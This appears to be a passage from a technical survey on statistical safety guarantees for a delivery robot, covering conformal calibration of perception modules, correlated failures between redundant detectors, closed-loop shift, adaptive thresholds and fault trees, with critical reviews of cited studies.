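The paper computes each stage's score from the model's own output, without using the correct answer. The first stage's score is 1 minus the probability of the tag the model predicted, the second uses the model's top-ranked entry, and the third uses its most probable type. A sentence therefore counts as covered when the model is confident enough, even if all three answers are wrong. The theorem still holds, but it limits how often the models' confidence is too low, not how often their answers are wrong. In a test on Twitter posts full of unfamiliar names, the joint and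 Bonferroni methods both reached 100% coverage, which would be very surprising if coverage meant that the answers were right. Kotte acknowledges that the method does not make an incorrect pipeline correct, but presents it as a way to know when to trust the full output. To support that claim, the scores would have to use the true tag, entry and type. For the robot, the equivalent mistake would be to score the detector by its own confidence instead of by how far its estimate is from the person.

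The test sentences were also harder than the calibration sentences. At α = 20%, the theorem guarantees at least 80% joint coverage if the data are exchangeable, but actual coverage was 76.6%. Kotte attributes this to the shape of the score distribution at large α, but the theorem holds for any shape. A check in the appendix suggests that the difference between the datasets is a better explanation. At a target of 95%, the first stage alone covered 90.6% of the actual test set. When Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and split them again at random, coverage averaged 95.0%, more than three standard deviations higher. At the 90% target, the first stage alone covered 86.0%, almost the same as the 86.5% for all three stages. The shortfall of separate calibration at that target therefore comes mainly from the difference between the datasets, and little of it comes from errors adding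 up over the stages.

Coverage of 96.4% is too high to count as a success, because a joint method should come close to its target, as it did for Cleaveland and colleagues. The theorem also gives an upper limit of 90.1% for scores without ties. Coverage was 96.4% at two different targets, which suggests that many sentences share the same score. With 200 or 500 calibration sentences, Bonferroni had the higher coverage. The study therefore gives an engineer little basis for choosing between the methods.

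The case for calibrating stages jointly is mathematical. If six independent stages each have 90% coverage, all six are covered at once only 53% of the time. Kotte reproduced this decline with synthetic stages, while the joint method's coverage stayed near its target.

### Splitting one error between two modules

A single score limits the total error but does not show which module caused it. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) addresses this for two models in sequence, where the first estimates an intermediate value and the second uses it to predict a final number. For the robot, the intermediate value could be a person's present position, and the final number could be that person's distance from the robot two seconds later.

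For each calibration example, they compute the total error R, which the second model makes when it runs on the first model's estimate. They also compute R₂, the error it makes when it runs on the true intermediate value. The difference between the two, ignoring its sign, is the first model's part:

ΔR₁ = |R − R₂|, so that R ≤ ΔR₁ + R₂.

Suppose the person will be 5.0 metres away. The predictor outputs 5.4 metres when given the measured position and 5.9 metres when given the detector's estimate. Then R₂ is 0.4, R is 0.9 and ΔR₁ is 0.5 metres, so the detector contributes slightly more to the error than the predictor.

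Calibrating the two parts separately, with miscoverage c for the first and d for the second, gives two thresholds. By the union bound, an interval that extends by their sum on each side of the prediction has coverage of at least 1 − c − d. This interval is often too wide because the two models' errors can cancel. If the detector's estimate had led to a prediction of 5.1 metres, R would be 0.1, but ΔR₁ + R₂ would be 0.7.

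To reduce the width, Zhang and colleagues multiply the thresholds by factors a and b between 0 and 1. No formula gives the coverage for a particular pair, so they test many pairs on separate data for miscoverage below α and keep those that pass. The tests are strict enough that they are unlikely to accept even one bad pair. This is a form of learn-then-test, which uses hypothesis tests to select settings whose risk is below a limit with stated confidence. If no pair passes, the engineers know that the models need retraining.

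The calibration data must include the true intermediate value, which the robot's engineers would have from a laser scanner. In tests on synthetic, supply-chain and stock-market data, the method kept coverage closer to the target than standard methods did when conditions changed for only one of the two models. It can also show where the change occurred. If a camera lens gets dirty, ΔR₁ rises while R₂ stays the same, so retraining the predictor would waste time.

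The decomposition does not make a limit per trip easier to meet, because it applies to one prediction at a time. If the planner uses only the predicted future positions, the engineers can calibrate the predictor's total error R on the detector's estimates. R then includes the detector's errors, so the engineers no longer need to sum over modules, only to take the sum or the maximum over frames.

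## Accounting for correlated errors

Many misses happen together, but the union bound adds up their probabilities as if none did. Low sun can hide a person from the detector and cause an error in the trajectory predictor in the same frame. This overlap makes a trip without any miss more likely, because the same number of misses is spread over fewer trips. It also weakens the usual remedy for an unreliable detector, which is to add a second one as a backup.

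### The overlap between two errors

Suppose two modules miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the modules always miss together. Rearranging the definition of correlation gives

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent misses would have by chance. The sum p₁ + p₂ counts every joint miss twice, so

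P(at least one misses) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both miss).

The robot's detector and predictor form a chain, because the containment proof requires both to cover the truth. If the engineers add a second detector that uses a laser scanner, and the planner keeps clear of both detectors' discs, the two detectors form a redundant pair that fails only if both miss. The table shows the failure rates when every module misses 1% of frames.

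| Dependence | Redundant pair fails | Chain of two fails |
|---|---|---|
| Misses never coincide | 0% | 2% |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 0.31% | 1.69% |
| Misses always coincide (ρ = 1) | 1% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.3 makes the redundant pair 31 times as likely to fail as independence would, and the chain 15% less likely.

The first and last rows are the extremes. If nothing is known about the dependence, the overlap can be anywhere between the Fréchet bounds:

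max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

For a chain, the worst case is the lower bound, which gives the union bound when the rates are small. For a redundant pair, the worst case is the upper bound, where the weaker detector adds no protection.

Two independent detectors that each missed in 1% of encounters would just meet the robot's limit of one collision in 10,000 encounters, if nothing else caused collisions. A correlation of 0.01 between their misses would double the rate of joint misses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) approximates the joint error rate of two equally reliable networks with rare errors as ρp + p², where p is each network's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.01, adding a second network therefore cuts the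 error rate by a factor of at most 100, however reliable each network is.

A low correlation can also be misleading when the two rates differ. Suppose the camera detector misses 10% of the time, the laser detector misses 0.1% of the time, and every laser miss coincides with a camera miss. The camera detector then never catches anything the laser detector misses, yet the correlation is only 0.095. Engineers should therefore report the overlap, as *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* recommends.

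### Three or more modules

For three modules in a chain, subtracting all three pairwise overlaps from the sum of the miss probabilities gives a lower bound on the chain's failure rate. This can't be used in a safety argument, which needs an upper bound.

Subtracting every pairwise overlap from the sum of the modules' miss rates undercounts frames in which three or more modules miss. If m modules miss in a frame, the sum counts that frame m times, and the overlaps subtract it once for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The net count is correctly 1 for one or two misses, but it is 0 for three and −2 for four. If three modules always miss together, in 1% of frames, the calculation gives 3% − 3% = 0 instead of 1%.

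A valid upper bound subtracts fewer overlaps. Draw each module as a point and link pairs of points until all of them are connected, without forming any loops. The result is called a spanning tree, and for K modules it has K − 1 links. Then

P(at least one misses) ≤ sum of the miss probabilities − sum of the overlaps on the tree's links.

To prove this, take a frame in which m modules miss. Since the tree has no loops, at most m − 1 of its links can join those m modules to each other. The right-hand side therefore counts the frame at least m − (m − 1) = 1 time. It counts frames without a miss zero times, so its average over all frames is at least the probability of a miss. Hunter (1976) derived this bound in *An upper bound for the probability of a union* and noted that a standard graph algorithm finds the best tree. With three modules, the best tree leaves out the pair with the smallest overlap.

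If the robot's three modules each miss 1% of frames and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, each pair misses together in 0.307% of frames. The union bound on frames with at least one miss is 3%, and the spanning-tree bound, which subtracts two of the three overlaps, is 2.39%. Subtracting all three gives 2.08%. The true rate can be anywhere from 2.08% to 2.39%, depending on how often all three modules miss together. The spanning-tree bound also works over time. If the tree links each frame to the next, the bound counts runs of misses instead of missed frames.

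More data on pairs cannot narrow this range. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification* proves this with two hypothetical three-stage chains. In both, each stage fails half the time and each pair of stages fails together 27% of the time, so every pairwise correlation is 0.08.

| | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| No stage fails | 27% | 4% |
| Exactly one stage fails | 0% | 69% |
| Exactly two stages fail | 69% | 0% |
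| All three stages fail | 4% | 27% |
| **At least one stage fails** | **73%** | **96%** |

Independent stages would give 87.5%. Chain B does worse, even though every pair of its stages is positively correlated. Positive pairwise correlation is therefore guaranteed to help only when a chain has two stages.

This uncertainty hardly matters for a chain with low failure rates, and the robot's range is only 0.3 percentage points wide. It is serious for redundant systems. If the three modules were redundant detectors, the pairwise data would be consistent with all three missing together in anywhere from 0% to 0.307% of frames, while independence predicts one frame in a million. Engineers who rely on three detectors therefore have to count how often all three miss together.

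### Overlap in a two-stage security agent

The study also measured overlaps in a language-model agent that inspects network traffic. The first stage classifies traffic as normal or as one of four categories of attack. The second stage identifies which of four variants of that attack it is. Each stage had a miscoverage allowance of 5%, so the union bound on the probability of a miss in either stage was 10%. The experiment covered six open models and two datasets, one of denial-of-service attacks and one of probing attacks, in which an intruder scans a network for weaknesses.

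For denial-of-service attacks, the correlation between the two stages' misses was close to zero for all six models. For probing attacks, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.78. To find out why, the study ran the two stages on different models, in all 30 ordered pairs. The average correlation for probing attacks stayed at 0.51, but it vanished when the second stage's results were shuffled. The correlation probably arises because some cases are hard for every model. If so, buying the second module from another supplier would not remove it.

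#### Correlation from nested labels

An earlier version of the experiment found an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.30 in the final version. The earlier correlation was high because the second stage's label (its correct answer) was just another name for the first stage's label in all 20,958 samples.

Misses are also correlated when one label is a finer version of another. Suppose one module detects whether a person is in the robot's path, and the next classifies that person as an adult or a child. If the second module's prediction set can contain only labels that the first module's set allows, every miss by the first is also a miss by the second. When the first misses 1% of the time and the second 2%, the correlation between their misses is 0.70, regardless of what the models have learned.

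Subtracting this overlap is correct for that chain because the two misses are the same error counted twice. It would be a mistake to assume the same correlation for a chain whose second stage has a separate task.

#### What the audits could prove

The study compared two ways of using test data to compute an upper limit on the deployed chain's failure rate, both with 95% confidence. A direct audit computes the limit from the number of cases in which either stage missed. This limit averaged 8.6% over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, 13.7% tighter than the union bound. A modular certificate adds upper limits for the two stages' miss rates and subtracts a lower limit for the rate at which both miss. The resulting limit averaged 9.9%, only 0.6% tighter than the union bound, because each of the three limits it combines has its own margin for sampling error.

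Measuring an overlap requires both stages' results on the same cases. Engineers who have those results can also find the number of cases with any miss by subtraction, so they can audit the system directly. The paper nevertheless presents the modular certificate as the option for engineers without joint access to both stages. The certificate makes more sense for longer chains when different teams have tested different pairs.

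The 13.7% does not measure the benefit of overlap either. For probing attacks, each stage missed only about 3.4% of cases instead of the permitted 5%. This lowers the sum from 10% to 6.8%, and overlap lowers the failure rate further, to 4.8%. For denial-of-service attacks, there was almost no overlap, and the direct audit gave a figure below the 10% union bound for only one of the six models.

Audit size matters as well. An audit can certify that an overlap exists only if it contains at least one joint miss. If the true overlap is q, the chance of this in n independent cases is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To make it 95%, the audit needs about

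n = 3/q

cases. By this formula, the 12 combinations needed between 102 and 2,966 cases. The study's first audits had only 397 and 109 test cases for the two datasets, and the direct limit averaged 12.4%, worse than the union bound. The figures above come from larger audits, with 3,500 and 1,376 cases. A cleverer method would save little, because the paper proves that any method with the same reliability needs at least about 2.3/q cases.

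For the robot's detector and predictor, with an overlap of 0.307%, the formula gives about 975 frames from different trips. If they contain just one joint miss, the engineers can conclude only that the overlap is above about 0.005%. This lowers the union bound for the two modules from 2% to 1.995%, which is too small an improvement to justify the effort.

### Programs written independently

Safety engineers learned long ago not to assume that separately developed components fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether these programs fail independently.

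Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

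The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would be about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

One pair of programs reached the upper Fréchet bound. A program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. But the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia program failed, so it would have been worthless as a backup.

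About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at the task's limited precision. Others forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed misunderstandings of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. They concluded that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also warned that the result applied to one small program, and that voting might still improve reliability, though by less than it would if failures were independent.

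#### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with language-model agents that write code (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

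Changing the agent or the language did not remove the correlation. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was drawing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them, which can be smaller than the one through all three.

Ron and colleagues also tested every possible majority vote of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 11,844 of the 17,296 trios never failed. This supports the method's usefulness less strongly than they believe, because one program caused 56% of all failures, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. Of the trios that never failed, 10,296 could not have failed because they contained at least two flawless programs. Voting removes errors that only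 one program makes, but not errors that two members share, and the worst trio still failed 419 times.

### Models that share data, architecture or conditions

Neural networks give even more reason to expect overlapping errors, because developers often train them on the same data. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for objects. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for objects. Using a different architecture or different starting weights made almost no difference.

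If two pedestrian detectors each missed 1% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.58, both would miss together 0.58% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the networks in the study made errors on 9% to 34% of images, and detectors with rare errors may behave differently. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors, which could bring the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks worse.

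Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. A safety check that raises an alarm when two models disagree would therefore miss 60% of their joint errors. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

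*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations need careful interpretation because each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no flaw beyond ignorance. Some of the correlation may also come from questions whose answers were in the training data.

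Two detectors can miss the same frames without sharing a fault, because some conditions are hard for both. Suppose each detector misses 1% of all frames, and all of its misses fall in the 10% of frames recorded at dusk. Each detector then misses 10% of dusk frames. Even if their misses at dusk are independent, the two detectors miss together in 1% of dusk frames, or 0.1% of all frames. That is ten times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent across all frames.

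A laser scanner helps because darkness does not affect it as it does a camera. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that some faults affect a combination of sensors while each still appears healthy. If the robot's software has the wrong position for a sensor, the two sensors disagree about where a person is. If the software delays or freezes the data before combining them, both detectors may work from old frames. Fault trees represent such shared causes with common-cause factors.

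#### Proving that a backup helps

The engineers want to show with 95% confidence that both detectors miss in at most one encounter in 10,000. If they could assume that the detectors miss independently, they would need to show only that each misses in at most 1% of encounters, which takes 368 encounters without a miss by either detector. Without that assumption, they must count joint misses and need about 30,000 encounters without one. Collecting that many encounters takes as many trips as supporting the hazard claim directly.

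Testing for low correlation instead would save almost no data. The correlation would have to be around 0.01 or less, and establishing that would take about 27,000 encounters, according to the approximation that Gottschalk and colleagues use.

The engineers can also calibrate the pair as a single detector. For each calibration encounter, they take the smaller of the two detectors' scores, rather than the largest score as for a chain, and set one threshold from these values. At least one of the two discs contains the person exactly when the smaller score is within the threshold, so the coverage guarantee applies to the pair however correlated their errors are. The floor on α still applies, so the pair needs as many calibration encounters as a single detector would for the same limit.

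## Keeping the guarantee valid when the system acts on its own predictions

All the calibration methods so far assume that the robot meets the same mix of situations in service as it did while engineers were collecting data. Calibration itself can break this assumption, because it is meant to change how the robot drives, and that changes which situations the robot meets.

### How calibration changes the data

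A policy is the rule that turns a robot's observations into actions. Suppose the engineers record the calibration frames under a first policy, in which the planner treats the detector's estimates as exact and passes close to people. The frames give a threshold of 0.6 metres. With the discs installed, the robot follows a second policy, in which the planner keeps an extra 0.6 metres from everyone and so takes wider turns. On wide turns, people appear more often at the edge of the image, where the detector is less accurate.

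Under the first policy, say, 5% of frames show a person at the edge. The detector misses in 10% of these frames and in 0.53% of the others, so its overall miss rate is 1%. Under the second policy, with the same detector, threshold and streets, 20% of frames show a person at the edge, and the miss rate rises to 2.4%.

Recalibrating on frames from the second policy might give a threshold of 0.8 metres, which would make the turns wider still and create a third policy. Repeated recalibration may converge, but it is not guaranteed to.

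*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) shows that engineers can still use the old data if the new policy changes only how often each input occurs. They correct for the change by weighting each calibration example by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. In the example, frames with a person at the edge would count 0.20/0.05 = 4 times, and the others 0.84 times. The correction fails if the new policy produces inputs that never occurred under the old one, or if it changes the true answer for a given input, as when a person who would have walked on stops because the robot swings out. Even where the method applies, the weights are hard to estimate for camera images. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), this difficulty has held back the practical use of such methods.

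A separate threshold for people at the edge of the image would be simpler. If the detector misses at most 1% of each group, the proportion of people at the edge no longer matters, though the mix within each group still does.

### Covering every position the robot might take

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) avoid closed-loop shift in *Perceive With Confidence* by using a score that does not depend on the policy. They studied a four-legged robot crossing a room with chairs. A pretrained detector draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs, and the planner keeps the robot out of the boxes.

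For calibration, they simulated 400 rooms of 8 by 8 metres with one to five chairs each, and ran the detector from the same 2,000 sampled states in every room. A room's score is the smallest margin that, added to each side of every box, makes the boxes contain all visible chairs from every sampled state, so the worst state determines the score. With each side extended by the threshold from these scores, the boxes in a new room contain the visible chairs from all sampled states at once, with a probability of at least 85%. This holds whichever of these states the robot visits, so the engineers can change the planner without recalibrating. The researchers used the Beta distribution to make the 85% hold with 99% confidence for their particular calibration set.

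The margin came to 0.75 metres on each side, so a chair half a metre wide takes up two metres. Retraining the detector on half of the rooms reduced the margin to 0.64 metres. Retraining it on three quarters of them raised the margin to 0.93 metres, because only 100 rooms were left for calibration.

To make such large boxes usable, the robot treats a place as occupied only if it lies inside the boxes from every view so far. This is safe when the guarantee holds in a room, because the boxes from each view then contain the chairs, and so does their overlap. If the guarantee covered only single frames, the overlap would leave out every part of a chair that the boxes missed in any frame.

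The robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms. The method's rate of missed obstacles also stayed below the permitted rate at every level the researchers tested. A baseline that calibrated the average miss rate over rooms and states had a margin of only 0.05 metres and exceeded the permitted rate at every level.

Closed-loop shift only partly explains the baseline's failure. The baseline's guarantee holds on average across states, but the test counted a run as a miss if the robot mistook any part of a chair for free space at any moment. A 15% miss rate per state could easily produce a miss in most runs, even if the robot visited the same states used for calibration. Keeping only the overlap between boxes from different views makes misses more likely, because a later view cannot restore a chair that an earlier one removed. A fairer baseline would score each room by the largest error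 along the path of one fixed policy.

Dixit and colleagues also changed how strongly the planner favours states close to the goal.

| Calibration | Weight on distance to goal | Runs with a miss | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over states | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over states | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst state | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst state | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The higher weight took the robot further from the mix of states used for calibration. With the baseline, misses became more common but collisions became rarer, so a change in miscoverage doesn't always show whether the hazard rate rose or fell.

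The hardware test used 30 arrangements of four to eight real chairs and a 0.73-metre margin taken from simulation. The robot stayed safe in 90% of the runs. With the baseline, it missed obstacles in every run and hit a chair in half of them. Dixit and colleagues conclude that their bound holds on hardware. The result fits the 85% target, but three failures in 30 runs are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 24%, which is above the 15% that the target allows.

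Their end-to-end theorem limits collisions as well as misses, but it makes four further assumptions:

- The obstacles do not move.
- The robot knows its own position and speed.
- The planner is correct, which means that it never takes the robot out of the space it believes to be free.
- New rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. The hardware test stretched this assumption, because the simulated rooms never had more than five chairs.

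The calibration also checks only the sampled states, while a walking robot takes pictures between them.

For the delivery robot, this method could cover lamp posts and parked bicycles but not pedestrians. The guarantee also applies across environments rather than across trips, so if the robot uses a street where the detector fails, the detector may fail there on every trip.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

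A single worst-case margin makes the robot cautious everywhere because of errors that occur in only a few places. Perception errors are often heteroskedastic, meaning their typical size varies with the situation. For example, camera images blur at high speed. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides a system's states into M regions and calibrates an error bound for each. A trajectory's score for a region is its largest error there. Each region has a miscoverage of α/M, so by the union bound all errors in a trajectory stay within their bounds with probability at least 1 − α.

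A reachability analysis then uses the bounds to compute every state the system could reach while its errors stay within them. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − α. Tight bounds matter because the uncertainty at each step carries over into the next.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. The track was 1.8 units long, and a neural network estimated the car's position on it from blurred images. With seven regions and α = 5%, the widest reachable set over 90 steps was 0.115 units wide, compared with 0.225 units when the researchers used time-varying bounds computed by the method of Cleaveland and colleagues. With only two regions, the new method did worse than this baseline.

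In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) gave the baseline more data for choosing its weights, which reduced its widest set to 0.177. The reachable sets, summed over all steps, were still 21% smaller with the state-dependent bounds (4.360 against 5.508), but the analysis took 256 hours instead of 48. They also analysed a small racing car with a laser scanner, for which the total area hardly differed (2.456 against 2.469 square metres), although the paper calls the reduction significant in both cases. The proven distance from the wall was about 21 centimetres, against 20 for the baseline.

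Closed-loop shift does not arise in either study, because the controller is fixed before data collection and never uses the bounds. The result therefore applies to an existing controller, and the engineers can't use the bounds to improve that controller without collecting new data. Waite and colleagues leave data from a different controller to future work.

*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* gives its regional bounds to the controller, but its theorem assumes that the calibration and test runs share the same controller. This is hard to arrange when the controller uses bounds computed from the calibration runs. The follower robot's success rate was 95% with regional bounds, 23% with a single bound suited to easy situations, and 73% with one suited to hard situations. These test results are good evidence for regional bounds, but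 they do not resolve the problem with the theorem's assumption.

### Adjusting thresholds while driving

Adaptive conformal inference keeps changing the threshold in service. The method, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), checks after each prediction whether the set contained the truth and then updates the miscoverage level for the next set:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

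Here α is the target, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.495 percentage points, which enlarges the next set. A hit raises the level by 0.005 percentage points.

The level can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the set contains every answer and cannot miss, and above 1 the set is empty and always misses. Hits and misses must therefore roughly balance at the target rate. Over T frames,

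|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This bound holds for any sequence of data, so closed-loop shift cannot invalidate it, but it is weak over short periods. For a single trip of 1,000 frames that starts at α₁ = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.199, so the detector or predictor could miss in up to 20.9% of frames.

All the misses can also occur in one trip. Suppose the robot drives for 19,800 frames past people who are standing still, and the trajectory predictor makes no errors. The level climbs from 1% to 100%, and the threshold falls to zero. Then people start to move, and the predictor misses in 200 frames in a row, because nearly all the past scores that determine the threshold are zero. These misses bring the level back to 1%. The average miss rate over the 20,000 frames is exactly 1%, as guaranteed, but every miss occurred in the last 20 seconds of the twentieth trip.

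The engineers can prevent this case by never letting the level rise above 1%. By the same balancing argument, a trip can then have at most 13 misses, because three misses in quick succession push the level below zero. When that happens, the set contains every position and the robot stops. A single miss at the wrong moment can still cause a collision.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later version that keeps coverage close to the target over any local time interval. This makes long runs of misses less likely, but coverage is still averaged over all frames rather than over demands.

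In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) use adaptive thresholds in a planner for a robot that moves among pedestrians and whose own state is uncertain. They define safety as a long-run average, the share of time steps at which the robot keeps its distance. If the limit on steps that are too close is 5% and each trip takes 1,000 steps, the robot could come too close at 50 steps per trip and still count as safe.

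In their worked example, the threshold is the largest of the last 30 prediction errors. The step size is only 0.0008, so the update would require a threshold above that maximum only after 23 misses in a row. Most of the adaptation therefore comes from new errors replacing old ones among the last 30, and little comes from the update that the guarantee depends on.

The update also requires the true answer after each prediction. For the trajectory predictor, an approximate answer arrives a moment later, when the detector locates the person again. Nothing on the street measures the person's actual position, so there is no true answer to compare with the detector's output, and adaptive thresholds cannot correct the detector's own errors.

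### People who react to the robot

Pedestrians make closed-loop shift harder to handle because the robot's policy affects both how they behave and how the camera sees them. Lindemann and colleagues' planner assumes that pedestrians do not react to the robot.

In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot first makes a plan without any safety margin. It then simulates how a crowd would react to the plan, calibrates the trajectory predictor on the simulated paths, and plans again with the new margins. It can repeat this several times before it moves.

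In tests with ten simulated people, the new method's margins covered 93% of the predicted paths, while the old method's margins, calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot, covered 85%. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of runs with the new method and 99% with the old one, so better coverage did not visibly improve safety. The old margins' coverage also stayed above the guaranteed 75%, so the experiment does not show that ignoring people's reactions to the robot breaks the guarantee.

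The safety theorem applies only if the repeated planning converges. It then gives a probability of at least

1 − αNT

that the robot keeps clear of all N people over the T steps ahead. With the study's α = 5%, ten people and five steps, this is 1 − 2.5, which is below zero and promises nothing. The same model of human behaviour also controlled the crowd in both the calibration and the tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why one round of recalibration worked about as well as ten, and they expect real people to require more.

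Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, calibrate on observed reactions and change the policy in small steps. They start with a safety radius large enough to be safe, run that policy many times, and find the radius q that would have been sufficient. Before switching to a new plan, they add an allowance for how much people's paths could change:

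new radius = q + β × (largest change in the robot's control inputs).

The constant β is an upper bound on how strongly people react to a change in the robot's plan. Suppose the first radius is 2 metres and the data show that 1 metre would have been enough. If the new plan changes the robot's speed by at most 0.2 metres a second, and each change of 1 metre a second moves people by at most 2 metres, the new radius is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 metres. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset for controllers that respond to the system's state during a run.

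This gives a guarantee for every policy along the way, which a long-run average does not. But β exists only if small changes in the robot's driving cause small changes in people's paths. A person at the kerb either crosses or waits, and a slight change in the robot's speed can change that decision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose decision to cross depends on whether a car accelerates. The allowance can also grow quickly with the length of the plan. If differences between two paths can grow by 5% per step, they can grow more than elevenfold over 50 steps.

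The method also needs a lot of data. Its confidence correction subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α, where n is the number of runs and δ is the chance of an unlucky calibration set. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, the corrected α is positive only with about 15,000 runs or more, and each change of policy requires a new calibration set.

The delivery robot's engineers can instead stop updating the policy and test it as it is. They fix the thresholds at values somewhat larger than the last calibration required, then record new trips in which the robot drives exactly as it will in service. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of trips contain a miss, they again need 299 trips without one. The trips include people's reactions to the robot, so the engineers don't need to model those reactions. Any later change to the planner requires a new test. People's behaviour may also change while the planner stays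 the same, for example if they learn that the robot always gives way and start stepping out in front of it.

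## Putting component bounds into a fault tree

The hazard claim determines how many new trips are needed to test the whole robot. Some parts are much easier to test alone. For example, a test rig can try the brakes thousands of times with no pedestrians present. A fault tree is a diagram that combines evidence about individual parts into one failure probability for the system. It can also include failures that no prediction set describes, such as worn brakes. According to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), Bell Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962, Boeing developed them for aerospace, and the standard IEC 61025 now defines them.

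### Gates and cut sets

The top event of the fault tree is the system failure whose probability the engineers want to bound, here a collision during an encounter. The basic events at the bottom are component failures, each with a probability attached. Gates connect the events. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

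Suppose the robot has a laser scanner as a backup sensor and brakes if either sensor places the person too close. Then

collision = (detector fails AND backup fails) OR brakes fail.

To keep the example small, this tree leaves out the trajectory predictor, the planner's software and the power supply.

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. The robot's minimal cut sets are {detector, backup} and {brakes}. A collision requires every event in at least one of these sets, so by the union bound

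P(collision) ≤ P(detector and backup fail) + P(brakes fail).

Trees made only of AND and OR gates are coherent, which means that one more component failure can never prevent the top event. Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, use this property to carry ranges of probabilities up a tree. To see why it works, let p be the probability that the brakes fail, independently of the sensors:

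P(collision) = p × P(collision if brakes fail) + (1 − p) × P(collision if brakes work).

The first conditional probability is at least as large as the second, so raising p cannot lower the result. The engineers can therefore replace each unknown probability with an upper limit and obtain an upper limit on the probability of the top event.

Coherence can fail once the hazard includes cyclists who ride into the robot after a needless stop. That accident requires working brakes, so a higher brake failure rate would lower its probability. The engineers can restore coherence by removing the working-brakes condition from that branch, which only makes the bound more pessimistic.

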